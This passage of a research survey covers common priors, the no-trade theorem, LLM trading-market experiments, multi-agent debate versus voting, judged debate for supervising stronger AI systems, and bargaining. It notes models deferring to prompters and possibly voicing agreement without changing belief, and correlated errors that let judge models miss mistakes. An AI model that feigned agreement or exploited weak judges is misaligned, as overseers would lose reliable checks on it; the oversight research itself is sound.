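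### Mistakes that act like different priors

Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper that first circulated in 1989, asked how careless agents with a common prior can be before they bet against each other. In each state $\omega$, an agent considers some set of states $P(\omega)$ possible and applies Bayes' rule to that set. For a perfect reasoner, these sets form a partition. Three weaker conditions are enough to rule out speculative bets in equilibrium:

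- The agent never rules out the true state.
- In any state it considers possible, it would know at least as much as it knows now.
- Any two of its sets either do not overlap, or one contains the other. This describes an agent that always recalls facts in the same order, even if it sometimes recalls fewer of them.

If an agent breaks any of these conditions, the result fails for some bet. Suppose A and B consider states 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, and a bet costs A $2 in states 1 and 2 and pays A $3 in state 3. In states 1 and 3, A considers all three states possible, expects to lose 33 cents and declines. In state 2, A rules out state 1, expects to gain 50 cents and accepts. A therefore bets only in state 2, where it loses $2. B has no information about the state but is willing to offer the bet every time.

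A breaks the second condition. In state 2, it thinks the state could be 3 but overlooks that in state 3 it could not have ruled out state 1. Geanakoplos shows that this mistake would do no harm if both agents' decisions had to be common knowledge before the bet took effect.

Other mistakes are harmless even without common knowledge. Suppose A always notices good news and never notices bad news, the two are equally likely, and a bet pays A $1 after good news and costs it $2 after bad. When the news is bad, A thinks the odds are even, so it declines. It accepts only when the news is good, so B refuses. B's refusal depends on correctly anticipating when A will accept. The result assumes that agents understand each other's strategies, and whether language models do is much of what we want to know.

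Geanakoplos also proves that agents who make such mistakes behave as if they had different priors. We therefore can't always tell from two models' bets whether their priors differ or their reasoning is faulty. The distinction still matters to a developer, because better reasoning would end bets caused by mistakes but not bets caused by real differences in priors.

Traders often mistakenly take prices at face value. Adding up the cost of a basket of goods is much easier than deducing what the weather must have been around the world to explain the prices. Traders who skip that deduction can end up speculating even if they handle the rest of their information perfectly.

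### Three traders and a market maker

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis tested whether language models can infer other traders' information from prices. Three agents trade a contract that pays £1 if a company's profits exceed a target. Whether it pays depends on three signals about the company's sales in different countries, each equally likely to be yes or no. The prompt states these probabilities and that all the traders share them, so the experiment supplies the common prior. Each agent starts with £1,000, and they take turns trading for three, six or nine rounds.

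The agents trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. If traders hold $q_Y$ contracts on yes and $q_N$ on no, the price of a yes contract is

$$p = \frac{e^{q_Y/100}}{e^{q_Y/100} + e^{q_N/100}}.$$

Buying yes contracts raises this price. The program uses a logarithmic market scoring rule, so an agent maximises its expected gain from the current round by moving the price to its own probability. If the price is 50p and the agent's probability is 75 per cent, it should buy about 110 contracts for £69, with an expected gain of £13.

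The no-trade theorem does not predict that agents will refuse to trade in this market, because the market maker pays for information by accepting losses to informed traders. An agent that knows something therefore has good reason to trade. A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that, in every Nash equilibrium, trading will bring the price to the contract's true value. To reach that price, the agents need the kind of inference that would lead them to refuse a bet with each other. To test the no-trade theorem directly, researchers would remove the market maker and count how often two models turn down a bet.

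Galanis used four information structures. The last column gives the price after each agent's first turn if all three reason correctly and look only one round ahead.

| Structure | Each agent sees | Contract pays if | True signals | Correct prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | its own signal | at least two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | its own signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
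| Hard | its own signal | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | the other two signals | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

In the easy structure, agent 1 sees a yes and moves the price to 0.75. It would have chosen 0.25 after a no, so agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal from the price, combine it with its own yes and move the price to 1.

The very hard structure requires much more inference. Agent 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are both yes, so the contract pays only if signal 1 is no, and it sets the price at 0.50. It would have set the price at 0 if it had seen two noes, so everyone can now rule out that signals 2 and 3 are both no. Agent 2 sees that signals 1 and 3 are both yes and leaves the price at 0.50. If signal 3 had been no, agent 2 could have inferred that signal 2 was yes and moved the price to 0 or 1. Agent 3 can therefore infer from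 the unchanged price that signal 3 is yes. It already knows that the other two are yes, so it should move the price to 0.

### What the agents did

The first set, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and eight models, ranging from the small open-weight Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of one model, and the other four combined different models. The second set, in April, had 576 markets and used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three single-model teams and one mixed team.

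In the table, a final price counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the contract's true value, and as confidently wrong if it is more than 0.9 away.

| Structure | Median probability of the true outcome, January | Correct, January | Correct, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | almost 1 | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
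| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The April models were clearly better in the easy and medium structures. In the hard structure, they were correct in only 11 more markets out of 144 than the four most capable January teams, a difference that could be due to chance. In the very hard structure, they were correct no more often than the January models, but they made fewer confident errors. Two thirds of their markets ended near 0.50, compared with 38 per cent in January.

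Galanis concludes that the models struggle when a problem needs more than two levels of reasoning about others. Most people in similar experiments also reach their limit at about two levels. The very hard structure is a version of a well-known puzzle in which people can see everyone's hat but their own. When asked about the puzzle separately, the models could describe it fairly accurately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market.

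A price of 0.50 could also be a sensible response to doubts about the other agents. Agent 3 learns something from the unchanged price only if agent 2 would have moved it after seeing a no. Suppose agent 3 thinks there is a probability $s$ that agent 2 reasons well enough to do so. By Bayes' rule, agent 3 should then set the price at

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

This is 0.50 if agent 3 has no confidence in agent 2, and 0.33 if $s$ is one half. To bring the price within 0.1 of the truth, agent 3 must be at least 89 per cent sure of agent 2's reasoning. The results of these markets would not have justified that much confidence. So the experiment may show partly that the agents lacked ability, and partly that they lacked common knowledge of each other's rationality.

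Some failures had simpler causes. In one easy market, an agent put the probability of yes at 75 per cent, then decided to buy 534 contracts. It noted that this would raise the price to about 0.995, which it wrongly described as below its own probability. The contracts would cost £465, but their expected value was only £400 by the agent's own estimate.

Such errors cost the agents money. If they had reasoned correctly, they would have gained £25 each on average. In the first wave, they lost money on average in every trading position, and only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit. Most of these models would have done better not trading at all, even though the market maker was there to subsidise informed traders.

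Mixed teams did about as well as single-model teams. A wider spread of ability within a team had no measurable effect on the typical market, though it reduced the error in the worst ones. In the very hard structure, the April mixed team and all three single-model teams had the same median error of 0.50. There is no sign that copies of one model found it easier to predict each other's reasoning than different models did. We can learn little from this comparison about differences in priors, because the prompt gave every agent the same one. With so few mixed teams, the results could also depend more on the particular models in them than on the mixing.

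Letting the agents post public comments made no significant difference in January either. Three honest comments would have revealed the answer, but the agents tended to keep their signals to themselves. Even in markets that lasted nine rounds, they shared more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which are always agent 3's turns. The first two agents did not become more open on their last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. This suggests that the models reacted to familiar numbers in the round count and did not plan ahead.

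OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These models reason far better than the ones in the April markets, so they may now be able to handle the very hard structure. But if the structure is difficult partly because models lack confidence in the other traders, a model would also need good reason to think the other traders had improved.

### Agents with equal computing power

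The argument by Li and Deng that limited computing power can lead to trade rests on what they call an *unfolding game*. They take an ordinary two-player game and have each player commit at the outset to an endless sequence of moves. If the players' moves in round $t$ are $a_t$ and $b_t$, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff from a single round, its overall payoff is the long-run average:

$$U_i = \liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_t, b_t).$$

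A program with limited memory can produce only sequences that eventually repeat, so cycle length serves as the measure of computing power. At first, each agent must use its full cycle length. Both lengths then grow without limit, while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. By the main theorem, the agents can approach a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if their cycle lengths eventually stay unequal.

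Matching pennies shows why. Each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 repeats HT and player 2 repeats HTT. Over six rounds, each move in one cycle is paired with each move in the other exactly once, so neither player can time its moves to suit the other's. Player 1 wins half the rounds. It could win two thirds by always showing tails, but that gains it only one sixth of the rounds. With longer cycles, the possible gain can shrink towards zero.

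If the cycles are equally long, one player wins at most half the rounds. That player could win every round by choosing each move to beat the other's, so the possible gain is always at least one half.

The problem gets worse if agents can use cycles shorter than their maximum. Suppose player 1's cycle is at least as long as player 2's. If player 1 wins less than two thirds of the rounds, it can switch to player 2's cycle length and win them all. If it wins two thirds or more, player 2 can reverse every move and win those rounds instead. So one player can always win at least a third more of the rounds by changing strategy, however much computing power the agents have.

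Li and Deng count only the absence of an equilibrium as trade, but agents can also trade in equilibrium. Two risk-averse agents do this when they swap risks as insurance, as do A and B in Geanakoplos's three-state bet.

Matching pennies would also have an equilibrium if the players had a third move, "stay out", which cancels the round and returns both stakes. If both players always stay out, neither can gain by changing its sequence alone, because a bet needs two parties. A cycle of any length can consist of one repeated move, so this is an equilibrium regardless of whether the agents have equal computing power or may use shorter cycles. Equal agents have trouble in games where they need to be unpredictable, but they don't need to be unpredictable to refuse a bet.

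The agents also choose their sequences once and never revise them, so the model does not include the continual adjustment that Li and Deng interpret as trade. They suggest that letting agents hold back some of their computing power could help keep markets active. The theorem gives little support for this, since it does not establish how much anyone would buy or sell.

### Bubbles in laboratory markets

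In a laboratory asset market, participants trade shares for cash over many rounds. They typically know enough about the payouts to calculate a share's *fundamental value*, what it will pay on average if they keep it. Human traders often push the price far above this value before it crashes. If everyone has the same information about the payouts, the buyers in such a bubble must have misjudged the value or hoped to resell at a higher price.

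The results for language models are mixed. According to Galanis's summary, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models priced an asset close to its fundamental value in a classic experiment where people consistently produce bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found outcomes ranging from agreement on the fundamental value to speculative bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) ran markets of 20 rounds, some with a single model and some with several models competing. In both, the average price rose above the fundamental value in the early rounds and later fell. Trading volume tended to peak around when the price did.

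Bubbles formed in single-model markets even though the traders were copies of one model and so shared a prior. The copies may have differed in their holdings or in the random sampling of their answers, or each may have expected another copy to pay more later. They could not all have been right, because some trader has to hold the shares when the price falls.

Accurate prices do not show that models avoid speculation, either. The no-trade theorem is about whether agents trade, and two agents could keep selling a share back and forth at exactly its fundamental value. To compare these markets with the theorem, we would need to know how many shares changed hands and whether the traders had another reason to trade, such as reducing their risk.

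*Machine Spirits* also found that advanced models adapted to less sophisticated ones and exploited them. Similarly, in the prediction markets, an agent's profit rose by about £14 for each point of its own score on an index of model capability and fell by about £11 for each point of its team's average. A weaker model therefore has good reason to be wary of trading against a stronger one, even if they share a prior. In 1,728 further markets, Galanis told the agents every trader's score and that higher-scoring agents earned more. Overall, this warning did not significantly change how much the agents traded or earned, though only the mixed teams contained agents with different scores.

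## Debate between agents with different priors

Agents in a debate exchange answers and arguments directly, whereas the traders in Galanis's markets learned about one another mainly from prices. Researchers use "debate" for two different procedures. In *cooperative debate*, agents revise their answers after seeing one another's. This can remove a disagreement that comes from different information, but a difference in priors may survive it. In *judged debate*, two agents argue opposite sides and a judge decides who wins, so the judge's prior matters most.

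### Announcing probabilities in turn

In the four-state example, A and B reached agreement by announcing their probabilities to each other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, show that any two agents with a common prior will eventually agree if they take turns doing this. After each announcement, the listener keeps only those states in which the speaker would have announced that number. If $Q(\omega)$ is the set of states that the listener considers possible and $p(\omega)$ is the speaker's probability in state $\omega$, the listener's new set is

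$$Q'(\omega) = Q(\omega) \cap \{\omega' : p(\omega') = p(\omega)\}.$$

With finitely many states, the announcements must eventually stop ruling any out. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

In the five-signal example, the agents reach agreement in three announcements. The true signal is 3. Agent 1 knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, and agent 2 knows only that it is 2 or 3. Agent 1 announces a probability of 2/3 for θ = 1. If the signal were 2, agent 1 would have announced 5/9, so agent 2 infers that it is 3 and announces 1/2. If the signal were 4, agent 2 would have announced 3/4, so agent 1 also infers that it is 3 and revises its probability to 1/2. The agents would naively have bet a dollar against each other before the announcements, but they no longer disagree about the probability and so have no reason to bet.

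Now suppose agent 2 interprets signals 2 and 3 differently, and both agents know this.

| Signal | Agent 1's prior, θ = 1 | Agent 1's prior, θ = 2 | Agent 2's prior, θ = 1 | Agent 2's prior, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The agents still give each hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and agree on how likely each signal is overall. When agent 2 knows only that the signal is 2 or 3, it has the same posterior as before. But agent 2 thinks signal 3 is four times as likely under θ = 2 as under θ = 1, while agent 1 thinks it is equally likely under both.

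Agent 1 again announces 2/3, and agent 2 again infers that the signal is 3, but this time it announces 1/5. Agent 1 infers the signal from this and moves to 1/2. The agents now have the same information, but they are still 30 percentage points apart because they disagree about what the signal means. If a contract pays a dollar when θ = 1, agent 1 will buy it from agent 2 for 35 cents, and each will expect to gain 15 cents.

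Even agents with a common prior can reach agreement before they have shared all their relevant information. Suppose A and B each toss a fair coin in private, then announce the probability that the coins match. Each announces 1/2 whatever it sees, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although telling each other the results would have settled the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare. If the coins were even slightly biased, heads and tails would lead to different announcements, and each agent could infer the other's toss.

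Agents with a common prior can also seem stuck before they agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which two such agents announce 1/4 four times between them and then both jump to 3/4. Each repetition carries information because it rules out states in which the speaker would by then have been certain. The paper also proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could have come from two rational agents with a common prior, unless one agent announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. So the numbers from one debate between two models are usually not enough for a developer to prove that the models have different priors.

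Many debates together can reveal more than a single debate about whether two models share a prior. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* highlights Hanson's result that, under a common prior, an agent that has just announced its probability should expect the other's reply to equal it on average. If Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5 per cent chance and Alice answers with 90, she should expect Bob to move, on average, to 90. In the original five-signal example, agent 1 announces 2/3 and expects a reply of 1/2 with probability 1/3 and of 3/4 with probability 2/3, which averages 2/3. If two models shared an accurate prior, then over all the questions where one announced 70 per cent, the other's replies should average 70. Replies that regularly stopped halfway between the two models' estimates would show that the models lack such a prior or do not reason as the result assumes.

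### What agreement costs

Aaronson proved that two agents with a common prior need to exchange only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits to agree within $\varepsilon$ with high probability, however much each of them knows. They can send two-bit summaries instead of full probabilities. He had expected to find that honest people go on disagreeing because the procedure takes too long in practice, but his result rules out that explanation.

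Aaronson gives a procedure that agents with limited computing power can follow while appearing to any observer to be perfect Bayesians. Its running time does not depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon^6$, which Aaronson concedes is impractical.

Imperfect communication seems to be a smaller problem. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, show that if agents have a common prior and their posteriors are close to common knowledge, those posteriors can differ only by a limited amount. Their results also cover noisy messages.

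All of this assumes a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a condition that a developer can check. In its example, a doctor and a diagnostic model have different information about each patient and exchange predictions until they are close. They repeat this for many patients, learning each outcome afterwards. The model is *conversation-calibrated* if its predictions are right on average for each combination of the doctor's latest prediction and the model's reply. For instance, among cases where the doctor had just said 40 per cent and the model replied 60, the outcome should occur 60 per cent of the time. The doctor has to meet the same condition.

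A short calculation shows why this leads to agreement. Let $h$ be the doctor's latest prediction, $m$ the model's reply and $y$ the outcome. If the model is calibrated in this sense, then on average

$$(h-y)^2 = (m-y)^2 + (h-m)^2.$$

Each reply therefore reduces the average squared error by the average squared gap between the two predictions. As long as more than a fraction $\delta$ of the conversations still have a gap above $\varepsilon$, each round removes at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$ of error. The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so this can continue for at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. The two need at most 1,000 rounds to agree within ten points in 90 per cent of cases. That is a worst case, and a long conversation makes the predictions more accurate. If they only have to agree on what to do, such as which test to order, the limit falls to $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$,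 or 100 rounds with the same values.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that meets the condition. Shared feedback thus replaces a shared prior. If signal 3 came up a thousand times and θ was 1 in half of the cases, agent 2 could not keep announcing 1/5 and remain calibrated. But this only helps with questions that resemble many earlier ones whose answers the agents have seen. Two trading agents could use it to predict monthly car sales, but it would be of little help in predicting a first strike at a new plant.

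Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks what agreement costs when the agents start with different priors and have no such record. For two agents and one question with $D$ possible states, the number of messages is on the order of

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

Aaronson's bound has no term like $D$. If the states describe 30 yes-or-no facts about a carmaker and its suppliers, $D$ is about a billion. Nayebi also proves that agents cannot avoid the overhead when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, and finds that noisy messages and limited computing power add exponential delays.

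Part of Nayebi's argument is that the agents can find a common prior however far apart they start, but finding one doesn't give them a reason to adopt it. In the altered five-signal example, both agents know that the signal is 3, neither can observe θ, and no further message will reconcile their estimates of 1/2 and 1/5 unless an agent gives up its own view of what signal 3 means. Nayebi's bound is therefore better understood as a bound on what agreement requires of agents that are willing to compromise on a prior. Developers can build such agents, but a customer whose agent was right about signal 3 might object to the compromise.

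### Why both sides want more evidence

Kartik, Lee and Suen prove in *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) that agents with different priors can each expect a debate to go their way. Suppose A gives an event a probability of 70 per cent and B gives it 40 per cent. Both will see a report, and they agree that it has an 80 per cent chance of being favourable if the event will happen and a 20 per cent chance if it will not.

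| | Before the report | If favourable | If unfavourable | Average by A's reckoning | Average by B's reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 70% | 90% | 37% | 70% | 60% |
| B's probability | 40% | 73% | 14% | 51% | 40% |

A gives a favourable report a 62 per cent chance, and B gives it 44 per cent. So A expects its own probability to stay at 70 per cent on average and B's to rise to 51, while B expects its own to stay at 40 and A's to fall to 60. Under the theorem, each side expects the other to move towards it but not past it, and to move further when the evidence is more informative. If the report were right 90 per cent of the time, A would expect B's probability to reach 59 per cent.

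Both agents would therefore vote to commission the report, and both might pay for it, because each believes it will move the other toward its own view. They could also bet on B's next forecast, since A expects it to be 51 and B expects 40. This could not happen with a common prior, because A could not predict which direction B would move once B had taken A's probability into account.

The theorem assumes that the agents agree on what the evidence would mean. If B thinks the supplier's reports are worthless, A cannot expect another report to persuade B, however good A thinks it is.

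### Debate compared with voting

In cooperative debate between language models, several agents usually answer a question, then read one another's answers and reasoning and answer again, for one or more rounds. A majority vote decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the vote alone. On seven tests, they compared a vote on the original answers of five copies of a small model with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate.

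With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72 per cent, a vote without debate averaged 77, and debate averaged between 66 and 74, depending on which agents saw which answers and for how many rounds. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, averaging 62 per cent for one agent, 72 for the vote and at most 70 for debate. Much of Qwen's gap between voting and debate came from an arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of open debate scored 76. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73 per cent. The results therefore show that debate did not improve on voting, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

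To explain this, Choi and colleagues treat each agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for the others gives the correct one with probability 0.6. After each round, it adds one count for every answer it has seen, including its own. Let $p_{i,t}$ be agent $i$'s probability of the correct answer after round $t$, and let $N(i)$ be the agents whose answers it sees. The symmetry condition is that the agent's belief equals the average belief of those it listens to:

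$$\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} p_{j,t-1} = p_{i,t-1}.$$

When this holds, the agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale. With five copies at 0.6, the expected number of correct answers is three, and the agent's new probability averages $(6+3)/(10+5)$, which is 0.6 again. Some debates move the agent toward the truth and others move it away, and these effects cancel out on average.

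This claim is stronger than the usual one, that a Bayesian agent cannot predict its own changes of mind. Someone who knows the truth can predict them, because evidence raises the probability of the truth on average. In the example with the report, if the event is going to happen, B's probability rises from 40 to 61 percent on average. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an agent's belief in the correct answer does not rise on average. The answers it sees are more samples from a belief like its own, and it counts them without weighing the arguments. This describes copies that have no new information to share reasonably well. It fits less well when one agent has found a document, or a step in a proof, that the others missed.

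Several studies from 2026 try to break the symmetry. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first make the opening answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five that differ most from one another. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one opening answer was correct from 79 to 91 per cent. It changes where the debate starts, but belief in the correct answer still follows a martingale. To change that, they also trained the agents to state their confidence and take account of one another's. If confident answers are more often right, weighting answers by confidence makes belief in the correct one rise on average.

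Averaged over the eight results reported for Qwen, ordinary debate scored 69 per cent, voting 73, and debate with both a varied start and stated confidence 75. Some of the gain could come from the extra training, but agents that had the same varied start and were trained to pick the best answer without stating their confidence averaged 73, so stating confidence seems to add about two points. In more than 26,000 ordinary debates, where nobody imposed variety, its correlation with the improvement from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

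In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add private critique, in which an agent judges the arguments it reads as well as counting the answers. If this judgement favours the correct answer more than the agent's existing belief does, its belief in that answer tends to rise. They train for this by showing a model two of its own conflicting solutions and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Before this training, a round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.6 points below a vote on their first answers, averaged over four mathematics tests. After training, debate scored 61.6 per cent, 4.9 points above the vote. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but debate training also helped two smaller models.

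The same theory predicts that the gain will fade. Each round changes an agent's belief less than the previous one, because the agent has accumulated more counts. The agents have also all read the same arguments, so their errors become more alike and the final vote cancels out fewer of them. On three of the four tests, accuracy did rise in the early rounds and then fall.

Another remedy is to debate less often. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) let one agent answer alone and consult others only when its output probabilities show that it is unsure. They discuss the martingale result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which states that debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a clearly correct response. The two results are compatible because such a response breaks the symmetry. On GPQA-Diamond,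 a test of graduate-level science, their method scored 65.2 per cent, compared with 62.7 for voting and 62.1 for ordinary debate. Its lead over voting is about five questions out of 198. The reduction in text is more convincing. On one mathematics test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method used about a fifth as much text as voting and a tenth as much as debate.

### Whether mixing models helps

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents were copies of one model. Choi and colleagues varied the agents, but only by telling copies of Qwen to act as a doctor, a lawyer, a programmer and so on. On medical questions, debate between these agents scored 84 per cent and voting 82. On school mathematics, voting scored 94 per cent and debate at most 89. Telling a model to act as a doctor does not give it a doctor's training, so these results are weak evidence about debate between models that learned different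 things.

Separately trained models generally break the symmetry condition, because their chances of being right differ. That alone does not make debate useful. Suppose A gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8. Each starts with ten counts, split between correct and incorrect answers in those proportions, and then adds both models' answers to its counts. On average, A rises to 0.617 and B falls to 0.783, so their combined average stays at 0.7. Models that only count answers therefore don't raise their average accuracy by sharing them. Choi and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for agents with different beliefs.

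Mixing model families raises the limit on what a good debate could achieve. If agents could always recognise a correct answer once one of them had given it, the team would fail only when all of them were wrong. Begin and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents from different model families. With those correlations, if two agents were each right 70 per cent of the time, at least one would be right on 77 per cent of questions when they ran the same model and 83 per cent when they came from different families. The team can gain the extra six points only if the agents can tell which of them is right. Liu and colleagues propose training for that skill, but they tested it only on copies of the same model.

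A fair test must compare a mixed team's debate with a vote among the same models. Otherwise the team may look good only because it includes one strong member. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) sets up this comparison for small open models and gives debate and sampling the same computing budget. If debate beat the vote, that would be good evidence that the models had learned something from one another. Galanis's mixed trading teams did about as well as teams of copies, which gives no reason to expect a large effect.

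Agreement between models in a mixed team doesn't necessarily mean that they have exchanged information. If two models start at 70 and 40 per cent and end at 55, they may have exchanged information, but one may instead have talked the other out of a sound interpretation of the evidence, or both may have split the difference. Zhu and colleagues note that models tend to defer to the people who prompt them, and a model that also defers to other models would reach agreement whatever its prior was. The distinction matters for a bet because an agent that expressed agreement without changing its belief might still trade at its old odds.

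### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. If an argument is too long for the judge to check, the opponent can point to its weakest step, and the judge has to check only that step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the formal version. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than what the judge could solve alone.

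The no-trade theorem does not apply to a judged debate, even though the debate is zero-sum like a bet. The theorem requires common knowledge that every agent likes the trade at least as much as staying out. In a debate, the developer assigns the sides and nobody can stay out. Suppose the winner gains a point, the loser loses one, and both debaters expect the correct side to win 70 per cent of the time. The debater assigned the wrong side expects to lose 0.4 points. Given the choice, it would decline, so accepting would suggest to its opponent that it had private information. Because both have to take part, neither can learn anything from the other's participation. The developer can therefore have two copies of one model debate for any length of time, even though they should refuse to bet against each other.

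The debaters' own priors have less influence here than in a bet, because each has to argue its side whether or not it believes it. The verdict depends on the judge. If the judge follows Bayes' rule, then for two possible answers A and B,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{debate})}{P(B \mid \text{debate})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{debate} \mid A)}{P(\text{debate} \mid B)}.$$

Two judges who give the same arguments the same weight can reach opposite verdicts if their priors differ. Suppose B is correct, and both judges think the arguments they heard were three times as likely to be made if B is correct as if A is. A judge who began at 60 per cent for A drops to 33 per cent and rules for B, while a judge who began at 95 per cent drops only to 86 per cent and rules for A.

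The judge must also assess how well a debater could argue for a false answer. A judge who thinks skilled debaters can make anything sound convincing will treat the debate as equally likely under both answers and keep their original opinion. So two judges can disagree about what a debate shows, just as two agents can disagree about what a signal shows. Nayebi objects to the original proposal partly because it needs a judge who is correct and unbiased.

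Experiments have begun to take the judge's prior into account. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims, where judges often hold strong views beforehand. After reading debates, human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and language models instructed to judge as particular kinds of people were right 78.5 per cent of the time. These figures alone do not measure how much the debate contributed, because a model may have learned the answer in training.

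*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) deals with this by recording what each judge believed before the debate. As the title suggests, people corrected their mistakes and the weaker AI judges did not. Judges who began with low confidence gained more from the debate, as expected from the calculation above. Final accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a developer who wants to replace a human judge with a cheaper model, because a model could score well by being right before the debate and still be useless on the questions it initially gets wrong.

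*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' views on subjective questions, then had them debate, and found that they were more persuasive when arguing for what they already believed. If the same is true of factual questions, the correct side has an advantage when the debaters' beliefs are accurate and a disadvantage when both debaters share a mistake. Separately trained models would help on questions where they disagree, because a developer could assign each model the side it believes. When they agree, one has to argue against its own view, as happens when a model debates a copy of itself.

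Mistakes are hardest to catch when the judge shares them too. Suppose an answering model and a judging model would each be wrong on 20 per cent of questions working alone, and each question has only one tempting wrong answer. If their errors were independent, the judge would initially favour 20 per cent of the answering model's mistakes. With an error correlation of 0.6, it would favour 68 per cent of them. On those questions, the opponent must overcome the judge's prior as well as the other debater's arguments, and the opponent may not see the mistake either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement on wrong answers among more accurate models, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

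Whether debate can overcome such a prior seems to depend on whether the judge checks the critic's objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates in which one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it and a weaker one judged. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from one adviser and no critic. Debate helped in the three most capable of five combinations of models. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. Debate had no effect in the other two combinations, where the judges checked far fewer claims once a critic had spoken, apparently because they treated the criticism as testimony.

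Rebuttals made no measurable difference in that experiment, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost. This suggests that separately trained models can be useful as critics without having to reach agreement. A critic from another developer is more likely to catch a mistake that the proposer and judge share, provided the critic is good enough at the task and the judge checks what it says. This suits code and logic, where the judge can check a claim by working through it. If the claim is that a union is bluffing, the judge has little to check and must rely on its prior.

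## Bargaining between agents with different priors

A carmaker negotiating with a union has no judge to decide whether a strike threat is a bluff, so it has to act on its own estimate. Both sides would usually gain from a deal, because a strike costs the company sales and the workers wages. The no-trade theorem does not rule out such a deal, because it assumes that the agents start from a Pareto-optimal allocation, and bargainers start from one that both can improve on.

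Suppose a supplier can make a batch of parts for $60,000, and the parts are worth $100,000 to a carmaker. At a price of $80,000, each gains $20,000, even if they have the same prior and no private information. The supplier's willingness to sell need not worry the carmaker, because the supplier's low cost explains it. AI agents already negotiate contracts of this sort. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers.

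Different priors can stop agents from reaching a deal, but they can also let them make deals that agents with a common prior would turn down.

### Deals lost to private information

Even agents with a common prior sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good, when either might turn out to value it more. They proved that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

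- The good always ends up with the party that values it more.
- Each party does best by being honest about its value.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

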